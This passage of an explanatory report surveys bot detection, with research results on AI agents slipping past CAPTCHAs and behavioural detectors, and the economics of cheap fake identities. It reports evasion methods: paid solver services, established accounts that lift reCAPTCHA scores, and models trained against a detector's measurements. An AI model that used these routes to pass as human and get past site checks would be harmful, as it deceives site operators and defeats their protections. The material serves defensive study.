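| 7,500 (75%) | 4,950 (0.5%) | 60% | 2,500 |
| 5,000 (50%) | 495 (0.05%) | 91% | 5,000 |

To catch 90% of hostile visits and be right in nine of every ten flags, the service could wrongly flag only about one person in 1,000. Venugopalan and colleagues' consistency rules wrongly flagged about 3% of 2,206 requests from students. They suspected that some students had been experimenting with disguised browsers, so the rate for the general public may be lower. DataDome advertises a false-positive rate of 0.01%, which would be low enough, but that is the seller's own figure. Overall accuracy is even less informative, because in this example a detector that never flagged anyone would be 99% accurate.

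The tolerable threshold also depends on how many visits are hostile. If the hostile share rose to 30% during a popular ticket sale, the original detector would flag 270,000 hostile visits and 14,000 visits by people, so 95% of its flags would be correct. A threshold that makes sense during an attack can therefore be far too strict when few visits are hostile.

Combining layers helps for the same reason. A second check that was as good as the first and made its mistakes independently would flag 8,100 of the 9,000 hostile visits but only 396 of the 19,800 people, so 95% of the visits that failed both checks would be hostile. In practice the mistakes overlap. For example, someone who uses a privacy browser through a shared address may look suspicious in several layers.

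Sites can also challenge doubtful visitors with a puzzle instead of blocking them, which does less harm to people flagged by mistake. But at the pass rates Searles and colleagues reported for reCAPTCHA's image grids, about 3,800 of the 19,800 wrongly flagged people would fail their first puzzle, and 7,650 of the 9,000 hostile visits would pass.

### Secret detectors

A secret detector is harder to practise against than a public puzzle, which attackers can work on in private for as long as they like. When the detector blocks a bot, the operator doesn't learn which signal triggered the block, and each new attempt may use up an address or an account. The company behind the detector can change the rules at any time without asking people to learn a new puzzle. It also sees traffic from many websites, so it can use what it learns from an attack on one to protect the others.

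The secrecy is only partial, because the scripts run in the visitor's browser, where anyone can see which traits they read. Attackers can learn more from the detectors' decisions. Venugopalan and colleagues trained a model on their bots' fingerprints and the two detectors' decisions. On requests it had not seen, the model correctly predicted BotD's decision 97.7% of the time and DataDome's 81.7%. An attacker could use such a model to look for gaps, but it would become less reliable each time the company changed its detector. Frequent changes therefore probably protect a detector more than secrecy alone.

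This kind of detection reduces privacy because the traits that expose a bot can together form a nearly unique identifier for a person's browser, and deleting cookies does not remove it. Gundelach and colleagues found that commercial services collect up to eight categories of traits, including fonts, graphics and audio. Browsers such as Tor and Brave alter some of these traits to prevent tracking, as bots do to avoid detection. Even so, Venugopalan and colleagues report that their rules did not wrongly flag most privacy tools as bots.

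Secrecy also makes mistakes hard to challenge. A person turned away by a website seldom learns why, and the detection company has a reason not to explain, because doing so would also help bot operators. Outsiders have trouble checking the advertised accuracy, and Venugopalan and colleagues had to buy half a million fake visits to do it.

A few companies make many of these decisions. In the study by Gundelach and colleagues, 37% of the sites using Cloudflare's infrastructure blocked at least one of the four automated browsers, compared with 26% for Akamai and 5% for Google. Blocking depended on the provider, not the site's popularity. Cloudflare served 22.7% of all websites in May 2026, and Google's reCAPTCHA accounted for 92% of the deployments that Ousat and colleagues found. If one of these companies misjudges a person or an honest bot, that visitor may have trouble on thousands of unrelated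 sites.

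## Can websites still tell a capable AI agent from a person?

In tests published in 2026, researchers could tell nearly every AI agent from a person, but the defences that websites use let many of the same agents in. Most of those agents were running unmodified. Evidence on agents whose operators try to hide them is more limited and less encouraging for websites.

### Agents against working defences

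In early 2026, Fayolle and colleagues put up ten near-identical websites. One had no protection, seven had one defence each, and two combined several. The researchers sent six AI agents, three simple scrapers and three browser-automation tools to these sites, and made 40 visits themselves for comparison. To succeed, an agent normally had to submit a short form with a code that changed on every visit, which proved that it had reached the live page.

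OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, and Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, when it ran on Sonnet 4.5, were the only two agents that got past every defence. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which runs in the cloud, failed only where the site used Turnstile, Cloudflare's mostly invisible replacement for CAPTCHAs. The other three got stuck at a CAPTCHA made by Prosopo. One of them, Browser Use, sometimes found the right button but failed to click it. Two of the simplest defences, a robots.txt file, which site owners use to ask bots to stay away, and a filter that rejects known bot names, stopped none of the six agents.

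Some of the failures were refusals. Claude for Chrome declined to solve the Prosopo CAPTCHA in 20 attempts, citing rules against getting around human checks, and Fayolle and colleagues counted these attempts as blocked. Similarly, Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, would not fill in any of the login forms that Ousat and colleagues tested. Refusals protect a website only if whoever runs the agent chooses one that follows such rules.

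Ousat and colleagues set up seven login pages with different defences and kept them public for over eight months so that the defences could learn what ordinary traffic looked like. They tested eight agents, six of them as shipped, with 20 attempts at each page. The cloud versions of Browser Use and Skyvern got past many of the CAPTCHA puzzles because they come with solvers. Manus, another cloud agent, passed nothing. Only NanoBrowser, an extension that works inside a person's everyday Chrome browser, consistently passed reCAPTCHA v3.

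### What solver services can sell

Ousat and colleagues also hired seven solver services and ran 100 trials of each service on each defence it supported. They checked every answer with the company behind the defence rather than relying on the solver's own report.

| Defence | Services that offered it | Passed | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA v2 | 7 of 7 | 100% | 49 to 53 seconds |
| Turnstile | 6 of 7 | 100% | 14 to 17 seconds |
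| hCaptcha, easy setting | 2 of 7 | 100% | 55 seconds |
| hCaptcha, hard setting | 2 of 7 | 58% and 100% | 93 seconds |
| reCAPTCHA v3 | 7 of 7 | 0% to 63% | 18 seconds |

The cheapest service charged $0.10 to $1.00 per 1,000 solves, depending on the type of puzzle, but supported neither hCaptcha nor Turnstile. The most expensive charged $2 to $5. The two that supported hCaptcha charged between $1.45 and $2.99, and one of them failed 42% of the hard puzzles. Hard puzzles therefore still limit which services an attacker can use, though they did not stop the better of these two.

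The solver services did much worse on reCAPTCHA v3 because it scores the browser session, and a session that a service has just started has little history. A visitor can easily send a puzzle elsewhere to be solved, since the answer is the same wherever somebody works it out.

The average success rate of 23% makes this defence look stronger than it is. Three of the services never passed, while the best passed 63% of the time, and an attacker would hire the best. That service charged at most $3.00 per 1,000 solves. If it charged for failures too, then

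cost per accepted visit = ($3.00 ÷ 1,000) ÷ 0.63 ≈ $0.005

At half a cent per visit, the price would put off only attackers who earn very little from each one.

### The account behind the browser

Ousat and colleagues used four agents they could run themselves to test what reCAPTCHA v3 scores depend on. They kept each agent's task and its way of typing and clicking the same, and changed only the browser and the signed-in account. With a fresh browser or a new account, every agent failed every time, scoring 0.1 out of 1.0. With an established account in a browser with a long history, the same agents scored between 0.7 and 1.0 whenever they completed the login.

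The agents' behaviour had not changed, so it could not explain the difference. This is surprising, because earlier attacks on reCAPTCHA v3 had concentrated on imitating human mouse movements. The choice of AI model did not affect the verdict either. Ousat and colleagues ran two of the agents on four models each, and every completed login scored at least 0.9, although completion rates ranged from 55% to 99% depending on the model. A more capable model could therefore make an agent better at its task without making it more likely to pass the detector.

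Ousat and colleagues argue that a detector must accept signals that ordinary people have, or it would block them, but attackers can then obtain the same signals. Limiting how much each account can do would reduce what attackers save by reusing one.

The result may not hold for other detectors. In these tests, the account had no effect on Turnstile's response, which depended mainly on how the agent's software controlled the browser. Ousat and colleagues also used only desktop Chrome.

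Fayolle and colleagues got a different result on reCAPTCHA v3, which let in several agents and all three ordinary automation tools. Their visits came from well-regarded university addresses, and their websites had been collecting traffic for only about three weeks, so Google may have had little to compare the visits with. Either difference could explain why the results disagree. The disagreement also means that a pass rate from one website is a poor guide to the pass rate on another.

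### Traits that identify agents

Agents that passed the defences still left evidence of what they were. Fayolle and colleagues used 1,370 visits to train and test a classifier that either named the tool behind a visit or labelled the visit as human. In each of ten runs, they trained it on a different four-fifths of the visits and tested it on the rest.

In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) also used behaviour as evidence. They built a seven-page website designed to bring out differences in how visitors use a page. One page, for example, had a button that appeared only when the pointer moved over a panel. Six agents and three traditional crawlers (which follow links without using the pages) each went through the site 30 times, and 30 volunteers each went through it once.

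| Evidence used | Fayolle and colleagues | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Internet address | 59.6% | Not tested alone |
| Encrypted connection | 45.4% | 76.7% |
| Headers and browser traits | 93.1% | 82.0% (headers only) |
| Timing of requests | Not tested | 85.7% |
| Behaviour on the page | Not tested | 100% |
| Everything together | 99.3% | 100% |

The percentages are the share of visits that each classifier labelled correctly. Naming the exact tool is harder than separating people from software, so a low figure doesn't always mean the classifier mistook agents for people. The classifier that used connection data, for instance, could not tell the Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents apart, but it identified the human visits well.

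Some agents were easy to identify because they did little to hide. In the tests by Kang and colleagues, the Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents sent headers that named Chrome's windowless mode, which people don't use. In 89% of its requests, Browser Use sent combinations of headers that no real browser would produce. In the tests by Fayolle and colleagues, ChatGPT Agent signed its requests to identify itself and always reported the same unusual screen size and 13 processor cores.

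Cloud agents can hide their location more easily than the rest of their setup. Browser Use and Skyvern advertise residential proxies, and their ordinary cloud services each reached the test sites through about 35 networks. Only 1% to 2% of their addresses looked like those of data centres. By contrast, 98% of visits from Browser Use's "stealth" mode came from data-centre addresses, which helps explain why it failed more tests than the ordinary version. Crawl4AI's stealth mode reported a browser setting with a value that isn't part of the web standard.

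Agents that run on a person's own computer are harder to detect. They share the computer's address and often its browser, and an agent that runs as a browser extension can also use the person's cookies. Fayolle and colleagues could not reliably distinguish such agents from people by address and connection alone, and had to rely on small differences in the browser.

The agents behaved differently mainly because they read and control pages in different ways. The Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents work from screenshots, so they moved a pointer and typed one character at a time. Skyvern put whole entries into the form without pressing any keys. Only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked the hidden button.

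### What near-perfect accuracy leaves out

Neither experiment included enough people to show how often its classifier would mistake a person for an agent. Suppose that a detector wrongly flags 7% of people. The chance that it would make no mistakes on 40 human visits is

0.93⁴⁰ ≈ 5%

So a detector with a perfect record on 40 visits could still have an error rate of almost 7%. For the 30 volunteers in the other experiment, the rate could be almost 10%. If the ticket seller from the previous section wrongly flagged 7% of its 990,000 human visitors, that would be about 69,000 people.

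The people in both experiments also had much more similar equipment than usual. Fayolle and colleagues made all the human visits themselves, on two Linux computers. Kang and colleagues had volunteers use the researchers' own laptop to protect the volunteers' privacy. The public uses a far wider range of devices, some as unusual as an agent's.

The perfect score for behaviour may be partly due to how the test worked. Four of the six agents skipped the last page in all 30 runs, while the volunteers were told to complete every page. The classifier's data included which pages each visitor had opened, so it could have separated those four agents from people without using subtle differences in how they moved or typed. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy may differ on other websites.

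Sites also need time to collect data on a visitor's behaviour. After a visitor's first three requests, the combined classifier scored only a little over 60% on a measure that balances missed agents against false alarms. A site that has to identify agents as soon as they arrive would have much weaker evidence than one that can wait until checkout.

Both classifiers could only assign labels for tools in their training data, so they could not correctly label an unfamiliar agent. An update could also make a familiar agent look different. Even a correct label identifies the software, not the person using it.

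### How people and agents approach a task

Roundtable, which sells bot detection, has also compared five commercial detectors, including its own, in the undated *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents*. The test used 150 automated sessions per detector, split equally between simple scripts, browser-automation tools and AI agents. The detectors caught between 33% and 87% of the sessions. Roundtable's caught the most, followed by Google's reCAPTCHA v3 and hCaptcha, then FingerprintJS Pro and Turnstile.

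Roundtable attributes the gap to behavioural detection, which the top three products use, while the other two rely mainly on device and network traits. This fits the results from Kang and colleagues, but it is also convenient for Roundtable, which sells behavioural detection. The comparison included no people, so a detector that flagged every visitor would have scored 100%. Roundtable acknowledges this omission and says it used the tools in their default settings, with no determined attempt to evade the detectors.

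Roundtable's two founders later helped run a more careful experiment on behaviour. *Process Matters More than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) looked at how visitors do a task as well as whether they succeed. Three of the four authors work for Proof of Human, which sells this kind of detection.

Researchers gave 30 short tasks, mostly from psychology experiments, to 97 people and three AI models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model did the full set 50 times. In one task, the player repeatedly picks a card from one of four decks, some riskier than others. The result is the player's final winnings, while the process includes how often the player stays with a deck after a win or leaves it after a loss. In memory tasks, the process includes which items in a list the player tends to forget.

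On 13 of the 30 tasks, the models did about as well as people. Rmus and colleagues trained classifiers for each task and measured their AUC, the probability that a classifier rates a randomly chosen agent as more machine-like than a randomly chosen person. Guessing would give 0.5. On those 13 tasks, classifiers that saw only the final result averaged 0.55, while those that saw the process averaged 0.88. Even on image CAPTCHAs that both solved equally well, people and models clicked the squares in different orders.

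An AUC of 0.88 is good, but a site could not safely block visitors based on one such task. Suppose people's and agents' scores follow bell curves of the same width. An AUC of 0.88 then means the average agent scores 1.66 standard deviations above the average person. To flag only 1% of people by mistake, the site must set its threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the average person, which is 0.67 above the average agent. It would then catch only about 25% of agents.

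The site could catch more agents by using more tasks. If four tasks were equally informative and their errors were independent, it could catch about 84% of agents with the same 1% false-alarm rate. But each task can take up to a minute, and many customers would leave before finishing four.

### Training an agent against the detector

Rmus and colleagues also tested whether training a model to behave like a person helps it pass as one. They used three of the tasks, in text form, and counted how often a detector judged a model's session to be human. Commercial models without this training passed at most 20% of the time. Centaur, a model that other researchers had trained on more than 10 million human decisions from psychology experiments, passed 44% of the time.

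They then trained several open models. Some learned to copy the choices people made at each step of the task, while others also learned to match the overall patterns that the detector measured.

| What the model learned | Tested on the measurements used in training | Tested on other measurements of the same task | Tested on a different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's individual choices | 42% | 34% | 17% |
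| The patterns the detector measured as well | 66% | 39% | 20% |

Training against the detector worked well when the attacker knew what the detector measured. The average pass rate rose to 66%, and the largest model reached 90.5%. The advantage shrank when the detector used other measurements of the same task. On a different task, the trained models did no better than commercial models without this training had done on the original tasks.

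These results favour a defender who keeps the measurements secret and changes the tasks often. However, an attacker can start training again with enough examples of people doing the new task, and Rmus and colleagues worked from sessions with fewer than 100 people. A company could also retrain its detector on the disguised models once it had caught some of them, but Rmus and colleagues did not test this. Their experiment used only text, so it does not show whether an agent could learn to match human pointer movements and timing in a real browser.

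### Two cases from autumn 2026

*Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports two incidents in which visitors were not what they appeared to be. Both accounts come from Cequence, which sells bot detection.

In one week of October, bots posing as a widely used consumer AI agent visited an online marketplace's sign-in page 414,210 times to try stolen usernames and passwords. Every visit ended in an error. The bots made about one and a half times as many visits as all the genuine agents that Cequence counted across five industries that week.

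The copied name could help the attackers only if the marketplace treated known agents leniently. Requiring a cryptographic signature would have exposed them, because a bot can copy an agent's name but not its secret key. Their behaviour was also a strong clue, since a genuine shopping assistant would sometimes look at a product or sign in successfully.

The other incident involved a real agent that looked like a person. In September, a large consumer platform launched a personal agent, and the next day a telecoms company's websites began receiving a new stream of visits. Within three weeks, this traffic grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The visitors signed in, completed the extra security step, read bills and put phones in shopping carts, while appearing to use an ordinary desktop browser.

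After a browser update, the telecoms company's customers took about two weeks to move to the new version, but the share of these visitors using it rose from almost none to about 98% in 48 hours. This suggested that a single operator was updating many cloud browsers at once. Cequence classed more than 270,000 of the transactions as automated but not malicious, and the company let the agent continue under monitoring.

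To see this pattern, the company needed thousands of visits and a record of how quickly its real customers updated their browsers. The method would probably miss a small operator. It would also not work on an agent that runs in each customer's own browser, because that browser would update on the customer's schedule.

A signature requirement would not have caught the agent either, because it passed as a person. The telecoms company also had no obvious reason to block it, since the agent seemed to be doing what customers wanted.

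### When the operator is hiding the agent

Most of the high detection rates come from tests in which nobody tried hard to avoid detection. Fayolle and colleagues used the agents' ready-made stealth settings, some of which were badly designed. Kang and colleagues left the study of agents that imitate people to future work. They argue that a disguise would take a lot of effort because it would have to cover the connection, headers, timing and behaviour all at once, but they did not test this.

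Detection became much weaker in the experiments that adapted the agent or its setup to the detector. Ousat and colleagues changed the account and browser, and reCAPTCHA v3 went from rejecting every attempt to accepting every login the agents completed. Rmus and colleagues trained models on the detector's own measurements, and the share it caught fell from at least 80% to 34%. Cequence's figures are consistent with this. It blocked 3.51 million unauthorised login attempts at one consumer brand in 31 days, and says about 82% of them looked too human for conventional bot detection to stop. Cequence sells the behavioural analysis that caught them, so it benefits from that comparison.

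An overall detection rate can hide this weakness. Suppose that 1,000 agents visit a website, of which 900 are running as shipped and 100 have operators who are hiding them. If the site catches 99% of the ordinary agents and 34% of the hidden ones, it catches 925 in total:

(900 × 0.99) + (100 × 0.34) = 891 + 34 = 925

The site could accurately report that it detects 92.5% of agents. But 66 of the 75 it misses are hidden agents, the kind it has most reason to worry about.

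The site would also underestimate how many hidden agents there are. As Fortune (2026) pointed out, detection systems can count only the traffic that identifies itself as automated or matches a known pattern. In this example, hidden agents make up 10% of visiting agents but less than 4% of those the site catches. If their operators improved the disguise, that share would fall further, and the problem would look smaller to the site even though more hidden agents were going undetected.

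## Why are fresh identities so hard to stop?

Even if the ticket seller could tell which visitors to its site were AI agents, it wouldn't know how many parties had sent them, or whether an agent with a new name was one it had already banned. Both problems are older than AI agents. Douceur (2002) showed how little a system can learn about the number of parties behind a set of identities. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out what a community loses when its members can escape a bad reputation by changing names.

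### Telling two strangers apart

Douceur was writing about peer-to-peer systems, in which many people's computers share work without a central server. Such a system might keep copies of a file on five computers so that the file survives if some of them fail or cheat. But if one attacker is posing as all five, the copies give no protection.

The paper distinguishes entities, the actual participants, from identities, the names they appear under. All messages travel through a shared network that broadcasts them to everyone, so nobody can tell who sent a message from the connection it arrived on. An honest entity presents one identity, while a dishonest one may present as many as it can.

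In other ways the model favours the defenders. Every message arrives, nobody can jam the network, and everyone has strong cryptography. An identity can be based on a cryptographic key that nobody else can forge and its owner can keep for years. But the owner can also generate a thousand keys, and nothing about them shows that they belong to the same party.

Without a trusted authority, a participant can check that identities are distinct only by testing them itself or by relying on vouching by identities it has already accepted.

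### Testing resources directly

A direct test requires a task that one party could not do twice at the same time. Douceur considers three such tasks: replying within a short time, storing a large amount of unique data, and solving a computational puzzle much like the one Anubis uses.

All three run into the fact that some parties have more resources than others. The test has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so a stronger party can pass it several times over:

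identities one attacker can present = attacker's resources ÷ weakest honest participant's resources

Zakaria roughly estimates that a purpose-built program does Anubis's calculation 100 times faster than a web browser, so an attacker could pass for 100 ordinary visitors even without faster hardware. A harder puzzle wouldn't help, because it would slow attackers and ordinary visitors in the same proportion.

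The tests also have to be simultaneous. A computer that needs one minute per puzzle can pass only one test if they all fall within the same minute, but it can pass 1,440 a day, each under a different name, if they come one after another. Douceur proved that a single attacker can obtain any number of identities if a system tests them at different times.

This makes resource tests impractical at large scale. The ticket seller would have to make all its customers solve a puzzle at the same moment, and do so again whenever somebody new joined. Customers who were asleep or offline would lose their accounts.

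Storage is a partial exception, because the seller could keep asking for random pieces of the data to catch anyone who had deleted it to make room for another identity's data. But the test works only if the data fills most of each participant's storage for as long as the account exists.

### Relying on others to vouch

A system could instead accept a newcomer once q existing identities have vouched for it. If attackers control q accepted identities, they can use them to vouch for an unlimited number of fake ones. Fewer than q attackers can control that many identities if they have enough computing power to pass q tests.

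Timing matters here too. If honest participants run their tests at different times, even the weakest attacker can pass one group's test under one name and then reuse the same computer to pass another group's test under a second name. Each group of q participants then vouches for a different identity:

identities one weak attacker can obtain = honest participants ÷ q

With 10,000 honest participants and 100 vouchers required for each identity, one cheap computer could obtain 100 identities. If every attacker did this, a system that could tolerate a third of its identities being dishonest could tolerate only about one dishonest participant in 300.

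Douceur concludes that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible unless three conditions hold. All participants must have nearly equal resources, they must all test every identity at the same time, and accepting an identity must require more vouches than there are dishonest participants in the whole system. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic for any large system.

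Some systems that seemed to work without an authority relied on one indirectly. One storage network identified computers partly by their internet addresses, which a central body allocates. Another system used keys built into hardware, so it depended on the company behind the hardware. Douceur warned that changing such a mechanism for unrelated reasons could remove the protection, citing a privacy feature proposed for newer internet addresses. Residential proxies have since similarly weakened defences that count addresses.

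A central authority helps only if it limits each party to one identity. An email provider is a central authority, but it usually gives the same person several addresses. Many sites can also tolerate some duplicates, which count as failures in Douceur's result. These sites only need to make extra identities unprofitable.

### How free names hurt honest newcomers

Friedman and Resnick describe a woman who joined an online support group for people with eating disorders and invented a story to gain sympathy. After the group found her out, she appeared in a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and then in another. They also describe someone claiming to be a 15-year-old girl who deceived a group for parents of premature babies for months. The group then began checking that its members really were parents, and the suspicion put off some genuine newcomers.

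They model this problem as a repeated game. Each round pairs players at random, and each player either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each earns 1. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 2 and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. After each round, a fixed share of players leaves and new players replace them. Everyone can see the full record of every name, but a player can take a new name at any time for free.

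If names were permanent, players could cooperate with everyone except those who had cheated in the previous round, and players would not gain by cheating. When new names are free, a cheater can return as a newcomer and escape the punishment. In theory, players could still deter cheating by threatening to stop cooperating forever if anyone cheated even once. But a single vandal or mistyped key would then end all cooperation.

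In a sturdier arrangement, the model has newcomers cooperate with established players, who are allowed to cheat them some of the time. An established player who cheats when it isn't allowed and then changes names becomes a newcomer again, and has to accept the same treatment.

How often newcomers must suffer depends on how much a cheat stands to gain. Suppose that 10% of players leave each round, so about 10% are newcomers. Cheating an established player brings an extra 1 today. Returning as a newcomer costs 2 if the next partner is an established player who collects dues, because the cheat loses 1 instead of earning 1. It costs 1 if the next partner is another newcomer, because the cheat can no longer collect dues. The average cost is therefore

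(0.9 × 2) + (0.1 × 1) = 1.9

The cheat has a 90% chance of still being in the game to pay. If established players collect dues in a share q of rounds, cheating stops being profitable when

0.9 × 1.9 × q = 1, so q ≈ 0.58

Newcomers therefore have to accept being cheated in about 58% of their meetings with established players. As a result, the community produces about 5% less than it would with full cooperation.

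To deter people from cheating and returning under a new name, a system has to make a new name worth much less than an old one. Since nobody can tell a returning cheat from an honest newcomer, both bear the loss. Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement can do much better than one that puts newcomers at a disadvantage.

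The loss depends heavily on turnover. If 1% of players left each round, the loss would be about 0.5%. By the same arithmetic, dues would fail altogether if more than about 38% left each round, because too few cheats would stay to pay them. *Free-Riding and Whitewashing in Peer-to-Peer Systems* (Feldman, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2004) reached a similar conclusion with a different model, in which penalising all newcomers did serious harm only when turnover was high.

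In practice, the dues newcomers face are usually milder than being cheated. An eBay seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear but send goods to an established buyer at once. When people traded playing cards online, the trader without a reputation had to post their cards first.

Communities can also treat newcomers according to how earlier newcomers behaved. Feldman, Lai and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Incentive Techniques for Peer-to-Peer Networks*, simulated a file-sharing network whose members did this, and it nearly eliminated whitewashing without an entry fee or a central authority. However, an attacker could cause honest newcomers to be treated badly by sending in a wave of badly behaved identities.

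### How much should a new identity cost?

A simpler example shows what a charge for new identities can achieve. Suppose that honest dealing earns 2 a round. Cheating earns 5, but the site then bans the identity, and a replacement costs d. Participants value the next round at a fraction δ of the current one. Let V be the value of continuing from the next round with an identity in good standing. Then

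value of dealing honestly now = 2 + δV

value of cheating now and returning = 5 + δ(V − d)

Honesty pays when the first is larger:

2 + δV > 5 + δV − δd

δd > 3

d > 3/δ

If δ is 0.9, a new identity has to cost more than about 3.33. That is slightly more than the 3 gained by cheating, because the cheater doesn't pay for the new identity until the next round.

The cost of a new name could be a fee or the business lost while customers learn to trust it. Honest newcomers pay it too. Someone who deals honestly forever earns 2 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 20 in today's terms, so a charge between 3.33 and 20 would deter cheats and still leave long-term participants better off for joining. But it would keep out anyone who wanted to trade only once, because they would earn just 2.

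Now suppose that a participant gets one chance to steal 500. The same formula gives

d > (500 − 2) ÷ 0.9 ≈ 553

No honest participant would pay 553 to earn 20. Charging that much for a replacement identity wouldn't work either, because a thief who has taken 500 has no need to come back. By leaving, the thief loses only future honest income, which is worth 18 in today's terms. The site would have to keep new identities away from such large sums, hold a deposit, or make sure it could pursue someone for the money.

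Imperfect detection also raises the required charge. If the site catches a cheat with probability p, and the cheat otherwise keeps the identity, the condition becomes

d > 3 ÷ (p × δ)

| Cheating earns | Chance of being caught | Charge needed at δ = 0.9 | Would honest participants pay it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Certain | 3.33 | Yes, if they stay at least two rounds |
| 5 | 1 in 2 | 6.67 | Yes, if they stay at least four rounds |
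| 5 | 1 in 10 | 33.33 | No |
| 500 | Certain | 553 | No |

When detection is poor, a charge can even drive out honest participants while cheats stay. If the site catches one cheat in ten and charges 22 for an identity, an honest participant would lose 2 by joining, while a persistent cheat would still gain about 8 after paying for replacements. In this example, once the chance of being caught falls below one in six, no charge can deter cheats without also deterring honest participants. Wrongful bans make this worse because honest participants then have to buy replacements too.

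The same fee also matters more to some people than to others. Friedman and Resnick imagine a community in which money matters 100 times less to the rich than to the poor. In that community, a fee high enough to deter the rich from cheating keeps the poor out.

### When a good record makes cheating more tempting

Restricting new identities to small transactions caps how much a newcomer can steal, but sites usually relax the restriction as the newcomer builds a record. A thief can therefore behave well until somebody entrusts it with a larger sum, and then steal that.

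Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, analysed this problem for markets in which AI agents sell services. A better reputation brings an agent more business, which gives it more to lose by cheating but also more to steal. When reputations change slowly and there is no deposit, a better reputation makes theft more tempting if

share of each dollar the agent can steal > fee per dollar ÷ (1 − δ)

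The right-hand side is the value of earning that fee in every round from now on. In most of their simulations, Gatta and colleagues assume that an agent earns 6 cents per dollar of business and could steal 70 cents of it. If δ is 0.9, the agent's future fees are worth 60 cents per dollar, less than it could steal, so each extra dollar of business makes theft more attractive. If δ is 0.95, those fees are worth $1.20, and a good reputation encourages honesty.

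The market could require each agent to post a deposit in proportion to the business it handles, and confiscate the deposit if the agent steals. This reduces the gain from stealing, but it also ties up honest agents' money. In the model, a larger deposit gives honest agents less reason to invest in the quality of their work.

### One name for life

Friedman and Resnick proposed giving people the option of a name they could not replace. A trusted intermediary would issue each person one such identifier per community, unrelated to the person's real name. People could still use throwaway names, but others would distrust anyone who used one. Anyone who intended to behave well would therefore choose the permanent kind, and the community could trust newcomers from the start.

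The intermediary does not need to know which identifier belongs to whom. Friedman and Resnick compare the method, called a blind signature, to an envelope containing carbon paper. The applicant writes a new identifier on a letter and seals it inside. The intermediary checks that this person has not applied before and signs the outside, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter. The applicant can then show the community the signed letter, which the intermediary has never read.

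This scheme relies on the kind of central authority that Douceur found necessary, one that can recognise people who apply twice. Even then, a cheat could get extra identifiers by using other people's identities. The size of the community each identifier covers also matters. If one identifier covered every online auction site, a bad record would follow a cheat to all of them, but it would also link activities honest people may want to keep separate, such as selling sex toys and selling children's toys. Proof of personhood builds on the same idea of one identifier per person.

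### Agents that cost almost nothing to copy

AI agents make both problems worse because an operator can copy one at almost no cost. A computing test measures how much computing power the operator can rent, and one customer of a data centre can outdo thousands of people with phones. The number of agents is an equally poor measure of the number of parties behind them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents.

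*Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, May 2026), a survey of AI agents and blockchains, lists as an open problem how to stop one operator from creating many agents that appear independent, without relying entirely on a single registrar. It suggests basing uniqueness on a fingerprint of the agent's model, a statement from its operator, or a deposit. Douceur's results suggest problems with each. Thousands of unrelated people may use the same model, and one operator can use several. An operator's statement is useful only if someone trustworthy checks it. A deposit is another resource test, so a party with 100 times as much money can hold 100 times as many identities.

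Newcomer dues also work less well when one party can meet them for many identities at once. Friedman and Resnick's players use one name at a time, but an operator can put 1,000 agents through a month's probation at the same time and end up with 1,000 trusted identities. If the dues are mainly waiting or simple work, this may cost very little. And if agents receive a new ID for every chat, as Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024, every agent is always a newcomer unless the ID is linked to something more lasting.

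Giving each newcomer less influence has the same weakness. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a design for knowledge bases that agents maintain together, gives new identities very little weight in decisions. But if each newcomer had a hundredth of a full member's weight, 1,000 newcomers would still have the weight of ten full members. The paper therefore calls for measures outside the reputation system, including registration costs that fall on the operator and limits on how fast anyone can create identities.

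## Which defences against fake accounts have worked in practice?

Douceur's result applies to systems that have no information about their members beyond what they can test. Social networks also have records of who is friends with whom, and from 2006 researchers tried to find fake accounts by studying those friendships. Most websites used a simpler defence and made each account cost a little money.

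### Friendships as evidence

An attacker can create 1,000 accounts and make them all friends with one another, but persuading real people to befriend them is harder. If the attacker mostly fails, the network has a large region of real accounts and a region of fakes, with few friendships ("attack links") between them.

Two early systems, SybilGuard (2006) and SybilLimit (2008), looked for this pattern with random walks. A random walk starts at one account and repeatedly moves to a randomly chosen friend of the current account. According to *Exploring the Design Space of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses*, SybilGuard accepts or rejects an account by checking whether such walks intersect. A walk from an honest newcomer will almost certainly meet a long walk from a trusted account, because both move through the same part of the network. A walk from a fake account usually stays among the fakes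 unless it crosses an attack link.

Each attack link can let in roughly as many fakes as the walk has steps. SybilGuard needs long walks, while SybilLimit uses many short ones, so it lets in far fewer. In a network with n real users, the limits grow in proportion to

SybilGuard: √n × log n fakes per attack link

SybilLimit: log n fakes per attack link

On a simulated network of a million real users, SybilGuard limited an attacker to about 2,000 accepted fake accounts per friendship with a real user, and SybilLimit to about 10. An attacker who wanted 10,000 accepted fakes would therefore need about five such friendships under SybilGuard and 1,000 under SybilLimit. Both limits fail once the attacker has enough of these friendships, which in that network meant about 15,000 for SybilGuard and about 100,000 for SybilLimit.

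Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues (2012), in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, adapted the idea for a company that can see its whole network. Their system, SybilRank, works in four steps:

1. Staff check a few accounts by hand and divide a fixed amount of "trust" equally among those that are real.
2. Every account passes its trust to its friends in equal shares. The software repeats this several times, which gives the same result as calculating where a random walk would probably land.
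3. The software stops after about log n rounds, before the trust has had time to spread evenly.
4. It divides each account's trust by its number of friends and ranks the accounts. Those at the bottom are the most likely to be fake.

The division in the last step stops fakes from improving their rank by befriending one another.

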